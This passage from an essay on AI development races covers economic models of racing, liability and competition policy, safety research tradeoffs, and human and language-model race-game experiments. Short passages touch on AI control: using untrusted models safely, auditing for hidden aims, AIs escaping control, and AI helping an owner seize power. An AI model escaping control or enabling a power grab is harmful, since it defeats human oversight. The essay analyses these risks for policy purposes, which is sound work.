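If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent, the two figures fall to 69 and 20 per cent, and the externality becomes the larger cause on average.

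The order matters less for policy than it seems, because in the baseline either sharing the prize completely or holding developers responsible for all the harm they risk would close most of the gap. But the baseline has limits. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ leads three developers to choose the 50 per cent research share that Gan started from.

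### One developer slows, or all of them publish

If one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the level under the common rule, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, because they are still competing with each other. Their systems still produce most of the hazard. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, a reduction 27 per cent as large as when the same limit binds everyone. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, because once everyone is moving slowly, a month's head start adds little hazard and improves a developer's odds as much as ever. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which leaves speed to each company.

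Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm's commitment, since in their model other firms respond by slowing down. In Gan's model with *N* developers, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps regardless, and by speeding up if it is less. The threshold is three times for three developers and eight times for four. Gan's baseline is exactly at this threshold, so a little restraint by one developer does not change the others' speed.

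If every developer published its capability findings at once, they would all work from the same knowledge and nobody could get ahead, so the contest would end. Each developer's research would also make everyone's systems more capable, and so more dangerous. A developer would therefore affect the shared hazard and the shared arrival date in the same proportion, and would weigh them as a common rule does. The condition becomes *V* = *r* again, and average research falls to 0.06 per cent. With a lottery for the prize, average research stays at 0.33 per cent, because developers with separate systems still ignore two thirds of the hazard they create.

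Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal. Releases are delayed, which gives the publisher a head start; developers keep some research private; and foreign rivals can read the findings too, an effect his calculation leaves out. The last seems the most serious, given how many Chinese companies are close behind. The calculation also covers only catastrophes in which developers lose control of an AI, so it excludes the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with published methods.

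### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

A developer that has built a system must still decide whether to release it at once or test it first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice with two firms and two periods. Each firm can release its product in the first period, or spend that period testing it and decide in the second whether to release it. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before it does further harm.

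Suppose a safe product earns 100 in each period, an unsafe one costs its maker 100 in liability, and a product has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe. Releasing a product untested then loses 10 on average in the first period. If testing finds every fault, two firms that decided together would both wait.

However, each firm also wants to be first. If a firm that releases before its rival keeps 80 per cent of the market after the rival arrives, instead of half, its advantage is worth 30, but only if both products are safe. Products that share the same flaws are both safe 45 per cent of the time, so the head start is worth 13.5 on average. This is more than the loss of 10, so both firms release immediately. Each earns 17.5 on average, but would have earned 22.5 if both had waited.

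If the flaws are independent, both products are safe only about 20 per cent of the time, and the head start is worth about 6. Neither firm would now release first on its own. But if one expects the other to release, they will share the market and each bear only half the first-period loss, or 5, so releasing pays. There are two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release. Choi and colleagues call the second a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Similar products make early release more likely, which is worrying because developers adapt many AI systems from a small number of underlying models.

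Competition can also make firms release later than would be most profitable for them as a group. When tests are poor and the firms' products share flaws, the best test available is a rival's release, which costs the waiting firm nothing. Each firm would therefore like the other to go first, and sometimes neither does, even though they would earn more in total if one of them tried. As the chance of a fault rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, and eventually neither would release early even if they cooperated. This waiting reduces profits but may be good for everyone else. If an unsafe product would do very great harm, and the two periods count about equally, society does best when nobody releases in the first period.

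Choi and colleagues propose setting a firm's liability at the total harm divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is the benefit to consumers as a multiple of the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should pay half of the harm. This makes the two firms' joint interest match society's, but each can still gain by releasing before the other. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest regulating risky releases directly and reducing the advantage of being first, for example by supporting open-weight models. Their model suits a faulty product that its maker can recall better than it suits an AI that escapes control, which nobody may be able to withdraw.

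### The conflict with competition policy

Competition authorities have good reasons to resist mergers between AI developers, even if having more developers makes a race more dangerous. Vipra and Korinek (2023) expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards a natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They worry that quality would suffer because a monopolist has less reason to fear losing customers over an unreliable product, so regulators would have to enforce standards of safety and reliability. They also want authorities to stop a monopoly in AI models from spreading to the businesses that use them. In a later version, Vipra and Korinek (2024) add that concentration creates risks for the whole economy. For example, Choi and colleagues say that if banks and hospitals all depend on a few models, one flaw could disrupt them all at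 once.

Gan's model can't test the argument about reliability, because no developer in it gains customers by being reliable. The argument is strongest for faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers or leaked data. It is weaker for a small risk of a catastrophe that would harm every developer's customers, because customers can't avoid it by switching developers. Competition may therefore make everyday products better while making the race as a whole more dangerous.

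The Civitas Institute, an American think tank, argues from the histories of the telegraph and the pharmaceutical industry that regulation can protect large companies from competition, just as mergers can. It also objects to giving more weight to the risks of a new product than to the harm people suffer without it. A government that licensed only two or three AI developers would face both objections, and it would have to trust those few with a great deal of power.

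Developers could instead stay separate and cooperate on safety, but competition law may discourage that too. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of American antitrust action may deter companies from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when the benefits are clear. But under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, the authorities weigh the benefits of a qualifying joint venture against its harm to competition, instead of treating it as illegal from the start. The economic reason for this approach, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, is that much of the value of basic research goes to people other than the firm that pays for it.

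That reasoning supports joint safety research, which produces knowledge that everyone can use. It gives much less support to a joint slowdown, in which competitors would agree to do less research and release better products later. Gan suggests that the law could distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop their models would also have a chance to discuss what to charge for them.

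## What technical safety research can and cannot do in a race

Competition law leaves developers more room to do safety research together than to agree to slow down. Research can help most directly by lowering the safety tax, which is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. A developer with a two-month lead over a rival will be tempted to skip a safety method that takes three months, even if it is the only way to control a new model. If researchers find a method that takes a week, the developer can use it and still finish first.

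Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, point out that the safety tax may disappear when only safe products sell. Few people would buy a self-driving car that crashed often, however well it performed otherwise. But customers do little to discourage developers from taking a small risk of catastrophe, so researchers would have to lower the tax on preventing one, and somebody would have to fund their work.

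### Results that every competitor can use

Once a developer publishes a safety method, its rivals can use it for free. Suppose that three developers would each lose 100 in a disaster, and that a research project costing 5 would reduce the chance of one by three percentage points if they all used the results. Each developer would gain 3 on average, for a total of 9. But no developer will pay 5 to gain 3, and each would rather leave the work to the others. The developers also ignore the benefit to the public.

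*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that too little exploratory safety research will be done, both for this reason and because most of the cost comes at the start. It recommends public grants and also suggests compulsory insurance, possibly through an insurer that the AI companies own together, so that all of them would in effect pay for the same research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly, appear late or are hard to trace to their source.

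Even ordinary commercial harms may get too little attention from the companies that build the underlying models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products with it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value its safety work provides to others.

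A developer does have one selfish reason to share its methods, because a rival's disaster would hurt it too. If the project in the example cost 2 instead of 5, any of the three developers would gain by paying for it and giving the results away. But a method that saves a rival three months of safety work also helps that rival catch up.

Publishing can also reveal a developer's progress. In Ding (2026), *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, a developer finds evidence of a dangerous ability and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. The warning also hints at how advanced the developer is, so a rival may bring forward its next investment. More advanced developers lose more when this happens and withhold warnings more often. Paying developers to report produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a confidential channel alongside the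 public one can make rivals speed up much less often. The problem is probably worse between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

### When safety research also makes models more useful

Some safety research speeds up the race because it produces better products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, wanted to train AI systems to pursue goals that nobody could write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which clip was better. A second system learned to predict these choices, and the first learned to behave in ways the second predicted people would prefer. After about 900 comparisons,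 a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback was developed partly for safety, since a system that learns what people want is less likely to pursue a badly chosen substitute. But it also made language models much more helpful. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train a model to follow instructions, and people preferred that model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out that November and set off much of the present commercial competition. We can't tell how much safety researchers sped this up, because companies already had strong reasons to look for ways to make their models useful.

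Researchers also expect the method, like most current techniques of this kind, to help with safety only up to some level of AI capability, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025).

This overlap makes safety spending hard to regulate. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a regulator that must fix how one developer divides its computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. In his main case, the regulator's choice can leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. The regulator could remove that whole difference by learning whether safety work also advances capabilities, but none of it by learning whether safety research is unproductive. If safety work also improves the models, it delays them less and customers lose less, so the regulator can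 require more of it.

The overlap also makes spending hard to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research computing between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one company for one week and depends on how staff labelled their work.

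### Why racers spend part of the gain on speed

Even a safety method with no commercial use can make developers go faster. In Gan's model of three racing developers, each waits another month only if that month removes enough danger to make up for a worse chance of winning. More productive safety research removes a larger fraction of the remaining danger each month, but it also leaves less danger to remove. At the speed of the baseline race, the second effect is slightly larger, so the last month of waiting is no longer worthwhile and the developers speed up.

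The table gives Gan's results. "Research" is the share of computing power that racing developers spend on making their models more capable.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Research when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 86% | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
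| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at unchanged speed. But racing developers speed up, raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the three improvements in the table, this speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain in safety. About two thirds or more of the gain remains, so in this model better safety research is well worth having even in a race. Developers also speed up when safety research gets worse, as the first row shows, because waiting then improves safety too little to be worthwhile.

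A compulsory increase in the share of computing power devoted to safety has a similar effect. The baseline share is 5 per cent of all computing power, or about 9 per cent of research computing, which is already higher than Anthropic's estimate for itself. Raising the share to 25 per cent makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing and the rest has diminishing returns. By Gan's formulas, the risk would be about 46 per cent if development continued at the same speed. But racing developers put all their remaining computing power into research, and the resulting risk is 53.6 per cent.

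In a race, devoting a large share of spending to safety leaves the risk at 53.6 per cent. If a common rule also controlled the speed, the same share would bring the risk down to 4.1 per cent. Most of that difference comes from years of delay, since a common rule with ordinary safety spending already gives 5.8 per cent. A common rule limited to a year's delay leaves the risk at 47 per cent, not far below the figure for a large safety share in a race. Safety research therefore looks much less effective when compared with a long slowdown than with a short one.

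These figures may overstate the rise in speed, because the model leaves out income from customers. But it also holds each developer's safety spending constant. A real developer could respond to a rival's published method by cutting its own safety work, which would offset more of the gain.

The timing of safety work also matters. Gan models a single regulated developer and compares plans that take all the extra safety computing from customers. The best of these starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and reduces this to 5 per cent by the halfway point. It cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any model. A constant safety share that takes the same amount from customers cuts the risk only to 58 per cent, because knowledge gained early protects every later stage. These results assume that the regulator holds the developer's research share at 50 per cent, so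 the developer can't respond by speeding up.

If the extra computing comes from capability research instead, development also slows. In Gan's main case, the delay reduces the risk of catastrophe further, but it would increase that risk if nobody learned anything from safety research.

### Cheaper computing can help or hurt

Governments could also try to influence safety through the price of computing power. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, each firm buys computing at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. Leaving out constant multipliers, performance *p* and the odds of avoiding a disaster *s* are

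*p* = *X*ₚᵝ and *s* = *X*ₛᵅ / *p*ᶿ,

where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the computing a firm spends on performance and on safety. The exponents β and α show how quickly each improves with more computing. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as it gets more capable, so a high θ means a large safety tax.

If computing becomes cheaper and a firm doubles its spending on both safety and performance, performance rises by a factor of 2^β and the odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Safety improves if θ is less than α/β and gets worse if θ is greater. With α and β both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If the firm's chance of avoiding disaster starts at 80 per cent, doubling both raises it to about 83 per cent when θ is 0.5 and lowers it to about 77 per cent when θ is 1.5.

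Firms in a race can also change how they divide their computing, but Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition holds for identical competitors in equilibrium. More expensive computing makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Nobody knows whether advanced AI meets this condition. Jensen and colleagues cite language models from 2022 whose helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, but that is weak evidence about far more capable systems. The condition suggests another use for safety research, because a method that lowered θ enough would let cheaper computing make the race safer.

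The model also covers subsidies that lower the price of computing for one firm. Unlike funding for safety work, these subsidies leave the firm free to use the computing for anything. A very large subsidy makes disaster extremely unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured firm can concentrate on safety. A small one may make disaster more likely by funding more performance without ending the race. The result for large subsidies depends on the firm caring only about winning. A firm that also wants powerful AI as early as possible may keep hurrying after its rivals have fallen behind.

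Subsidising the more careful firm can backfire too. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and one firm thinks safety is far harder to achieve than the other does, it is better to subsidise the firm that thinks safety is harder. When their beliefs differ less, that subsidy often reduces safety. If the firms instead differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one. It then feels less pressure to cut corners, and its more worried rival won't cut many to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them in general.

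### Research that needs a brake

A developer may learn that its model is dangerous without knowing how to fix it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing partly because of this possibility. They use a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, while other research raises the level it has actually reached. Tests show whether the developer is about to exceed the level it can handle safely. If so, it has to stop or slow down, and the tests lose much of their value if it can't.

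Much of safety research consists of such tests, as researchers look for dangerous abilities, forecast progress and audit models for hidden aims. Methods for using an untrusted model safely also eventually depend on restraint, because they work only while the model's capabilities stay within a certain range. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability.

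The argument applies less well to research that makes a system safe with little extra time or money, since a hurried developer might use that anyway. Tests can also be useful when a developer won't stop. Staff can use the results to decide what to repair, outsiders can gain time to prepare defences, and the evidence may persuade a government to impose a common rule. Holding back one model for a few weeks is also much easier than leaving the race. Gan notes that Anthropic reports having delayed releases and limited early access to models so that its safety measures could keep up. The argument is much harder to answer when a test finds a serious danger, nobody has a remedy and a rival is close behind.

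The chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, now largely agrees. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that investing in prevention is no longer enough, and that developers must slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up." In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that keeping control of a model depends on careful training, on seeing what happens inside it, and on whether its developers are willing or required to hold it back. He knows the work firsthand, but a general slowdown could also protect his company's position. The speed of safety progress matters for such a slowdown too, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model it affects how far ahead of safety the leading firm goes before pausing.

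### Whether safety research needs the most capable models

The main objection is that slowing AI also slows the research meant to make it safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this view fairly before arguing against racing. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because what they learn from weak ones may not apply to stronger ones. Capable AI can also do safety research. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated safety researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more powerful systems. In its 2025 safety plan, Google DeepMind also expects AI to help people oversee AI.

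Anthropic reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. EconoTimes cites the company's estimate that AI-led research used about 12 per cent of its research computing in one week of July. If stronger models make safety research much faster, a month of work with next year's model could be worth several months with today's. Gan's baseline leaves out this effect, because in it a month of safety work adds the same amount of knowledge at every level of capability. His advice to do safety work early is weaker if the productivity of that work rises fast enough.

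But the need for capable models is a reason to reach a certain level of capability, not to move past it quickly. A developer that pauses can still use its best model for safety research, with more computing power each month as new chips arrive. The objection is therefore stronger against an early slowdown than against one that begins when AI can already do much of that research. Even then, some faults may appear only in the next model, which favours small steps with time for testing between them.

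AI systems that do research can work on capabilities just as well as on safety. If they speed up both equally, they don't by themselves help safety catch up, and a developer in a close race has strong reasons to assign most of them to capabilities. People also have to check their work, especially when it concerns whether those same systems can be trusted. Some other dangers aren't mainly technical. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an AI that does exactly what its owner intends could still help that owner seize power, or frighten a rival state into starting a preventive war.

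## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

The models described so far assume that each developer works out its best choice and expects its rivals to do the same. People often simply copy whoever seems to be doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a race model built around copying, and two studies from 2026 turned a version of it into a game, first for people and then for AI models. The Anh Han of Teesside University worked on all three.

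### A race in which developers copy success

In the model, 100 developers meet in pairs and race over a fixed number of rounds. In each round a developer chooses Safe, which costs it something, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and makes it *v* times as fast. Both earn a little from their products along the way, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An Unsafe developer may suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. The chance of a setback is *p* for a developer that always chooses Unsafe, and less for one that sometimes chooses Safe. A monitor may also catch an Unsafe developer, which then earns nothing in that round.

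Some developers always choose Safe and some always choose Unsafe. Others start with Safe and then copy their rival's last choice. Occasionally a developer compares its earnings with another's, and the better the other has done, the more likely the first is to adopt its strategy. Successful strategies therefore spread, much as useful traits do in biology.

Suppose the prize is far larger than the income from products. If everyone is Safe, each member of a pair gets half the prize. If everyone is Unsafe, each still gets half, but arrives *v* times as fast and keeps its winnings with probability 1 − *p*. Han and colleagues count earnings per round, so the developers as a group do better with Safe if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, if

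*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

Now imagine that half the developers are always Safe and half always Unsafe. A Safe developer gets half the prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one, or a quarter on average. An Unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, or three quarters on average, and it also arrives faster. Safe therefore tends to spread only if 3*v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

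*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If Unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, Safe spreads without regulation. Below 33 per cent, Unsafe spreads, and enforcing safety would make developers poorer. Regulation helps only between the two thresholds, where Unsafe spreads even though everyone would earn more if all were Safe. With five developers in each race, this middle range widens to between 33 and 94 per cent, because a single Unsafe developer can take the prize from all the Safe ones.

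The advice can reverse when the prize is so distant that products bring in most of the money. With the paper's main numbers and no monitoring, two Safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two Unsafe ones earn 2 each before setbacks. Unsafe development is therefore better for the group as long as the risk of a setback is below 50 per cent. But once that risk passes 25 per cent, developers who copy their rival's last choice tend to displace those who are always Unsafe. Han and colleagues would therefore have policymakers encourage risk-taking when the risk is between 25 and 50 per cent.

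This advice leaves out the public, because "social welfare" in the model is the average earnings of the developers. A company may gain by taking a 30 per cent risk of a setback even when that risk is terrible for its neighbours. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster destroys a Safe rival's earnings too, and the thresholds stayed the same when the prize was large. But a Safe developer facing an Unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so it has almost nothing left to lose. We can therefore infer little from this result about a catastrophe that would also destroy the losing developer's existing business or kill its people.

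### An experiment with a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play such a race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played a company racing against one anonymous rival, and after every round saw what the rival had chosen and who was ahead.

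Choosing Safe moved a player 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. If both players chose Safe in a round, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

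The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The chance of losing it was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind did not face this risk.

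The table gives the average earnings, calculated from the paper's formulas, of players who make the same choice in every round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against a Safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against an Unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 per cent, the better choice is to match the rival, so the players face a trust dilemma. Real players could also mix Safe and Unsafe steps. One Unsafe step is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and in a nine-round race it carries only a 10 per cent risk even when the maximum is 90 per cent.

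Fernández Domingos and Han pre-registered their study, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people who were more willing to take risks to choose Unsafe more often. To measure that willingness beforehand, they asked people to choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble had no detectable link with how they raced.

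The researchers added the 10 per cent version only after seeing how people played the other two. The Unsafe rate was higher in this version, at 64 per cent. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. It is not significant in an analysis that accounts for the pairing of players and for their age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The versions also ran months apart and drew different groups of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version.

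Perhaps the most striking result is how often people chose Unsafe at the highest risk, even though two players who always did so could expect 7 units each instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a new evolutionary model of this game. When players in the model strongly prefer to copy successful strategies, nearly all of them choose Unsafe at risks of 10 and 60 per cent, and almost none do at 90. The model came closer to the real results only when the researchers made this preference much weaker and random changes of strategy more common.

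### Copying the rival and falling behind

Neither prediction was supported, so the researchers looked for other patterns. In their main analysis, the strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would therefore choose it about 70 per cent of the time after an Unsafe one. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

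A player's position in the race also seemed to affect their choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, and each step ahead lowered them by about a quarter.

These findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose what to look for after seeing the data. A large dataset contains many possible patterns, and when there is no real effect, about one test in twenty will still appear to find one at the usual 5 per cent threshold. An exploratory result is a good reason to run another experiment, but it has not yet been tested against new data that could contradict it.

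The evidence about copying is the stronger of the two. In the main analysis, chance would very rarely produce so large an effect, and people in many other repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments also copy a rival's last move. But under the pre-registered statistical method, which accounts for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout, the effect shrinks by more than half and narrowly misses statistical significance. The best predictor under that method is the player's own last move, and people were less likely to choose Unsafe after choosing Unsafe themselves than after choosing Safe.

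The evidence that players are more likely to choose Unsafe when they fall behind is weak. The effect is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. It also appears only after both players have chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates show the reverse, with players slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when they are ahead. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's title. A better test would pair people with a programmed rival, so that the researchers could control who falls behind and when.

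### Language models play the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI; Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google; and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Five of the seven are small, cheap versions, although the paper's title calls them frontier models.

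Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

The models also reacted differently to risk. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted. The Gemini models became more careful as the maximum risk rose, but still chose Unsafe more than half the time when it was 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is close to the best strategy under the table of earnings for two players who trust each other.

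People varied far more than copies of one model did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to find common patterns of play in the opening rounds. People's games included all eleven patterns it found, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into just three. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices were harder to predict from its rival's last move. That move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but a poor predictor for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that clearly resembled people in this respect.

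The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 per cent. These races are a poor test of the prediction by Han and colleagues that more competitors make unsafe racing harder to avoid, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

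Instructions had a much larger effect. A model's Unsafe rate was 50 to 98 percentage points higher when it was told that its company's executive liked taking risks than when it was told that the executive liked avoiding them. It's unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of an older, weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 per cent of the questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move changes the race and 17 per cent of those about expected earnings.

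All this makes language models poor stand-ins for company leaders. The results would matter more directly if companies let such models decide how to divide effort between speed and safety, because the choice of model and a sentence in its instructions could completely change the decision.

### Role-playing governments and companies

Richer experiments give people the roles of the actual competitors. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game with cards and dice, players act for governments such as those of the United States and China or for developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all seeking to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played over four years. An outside party asked the three lead facilitators structured questions about what they had seen. According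 to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the games support the fear that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

The tabletop game includes both governments and companies, whereas the online experiment had only two companies, each with the same two choices in every round. But the game's rules already include a race, and the evidence consists of patterns its own facilitators remember. Without a comparison group playing under less competitive rules, we can't tell how much of the recklessness came from the competition and how much from the players or the game's design.

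RAND, an American research organisation, ran exercises on how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it favoured a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. This fits the idea that believing the winner will gain a decisive advantage is enough to make people hurry. However, the participants formed their own beliefs, and those already inclined to act boldly may have been more likely to see an advantage.

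### From players to companies

The percentages in these studies are almost no guide to how real developers behave. The players competed for a £2 prize against an anonymous rival, while a company worth a trillion dollars has a board, customers, regulators and staff who may resign. The tendency to rush when a rival rushes is more likely to carry over, because it requires only a fear of being overtaken. But the players saw their rival's choice after every round, whereas a company seldom knows how much safety work its rivals are doing. It may react to a release date or a rumour instead, and so rush when its rivals haven't.

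The largest difference between the experiment and real AI competition is who bears the risk. In the experiment, a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose only their own earnings, and a player who fell behind faced no risk. The main fear about advanced AI is a disaster that harms everyone. People in the experiment hurried more than half the time even when they bore the whole risk themselves, so a race can lead people to hurry even when the risk doesn't fall on others.

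It is harder to guess how players would behave if they shared the risk. Some might take more care to avoid hurting others. But a careful player would no longer be safe in second place, and a player whose rival is already endangering them both may see little point in being careful. Researchers could test this by changing one rule, so that a winner's setback wiped out both players' earnings.

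## What competition has done to safety work at the leading developers

The effect of competition on safety work is hard to isolate because we can't observe the same AI industry without rivals. The available evidence is a record of company rules, budgets, resignations and delays, and nearly all of it has more than one explanation. Companies also have a motive to blame their rivals, because that sounds better than admitting they wanted the money. The evidence that competition caused a change is strongest when the people who made the decision name rivals as a reason and their other reasons wouldn't have been enough. It is much weaker when an outcome merely resembles what a race would produce.

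### Safety rules that mention rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities outran the company's safety procedures.

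Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It blames a "collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet, so it changed the rule in anticipation.

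An appendix replaces the old promise with three that depend on what competitors do. A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could, for example, compress two years of AI progress into one.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
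| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

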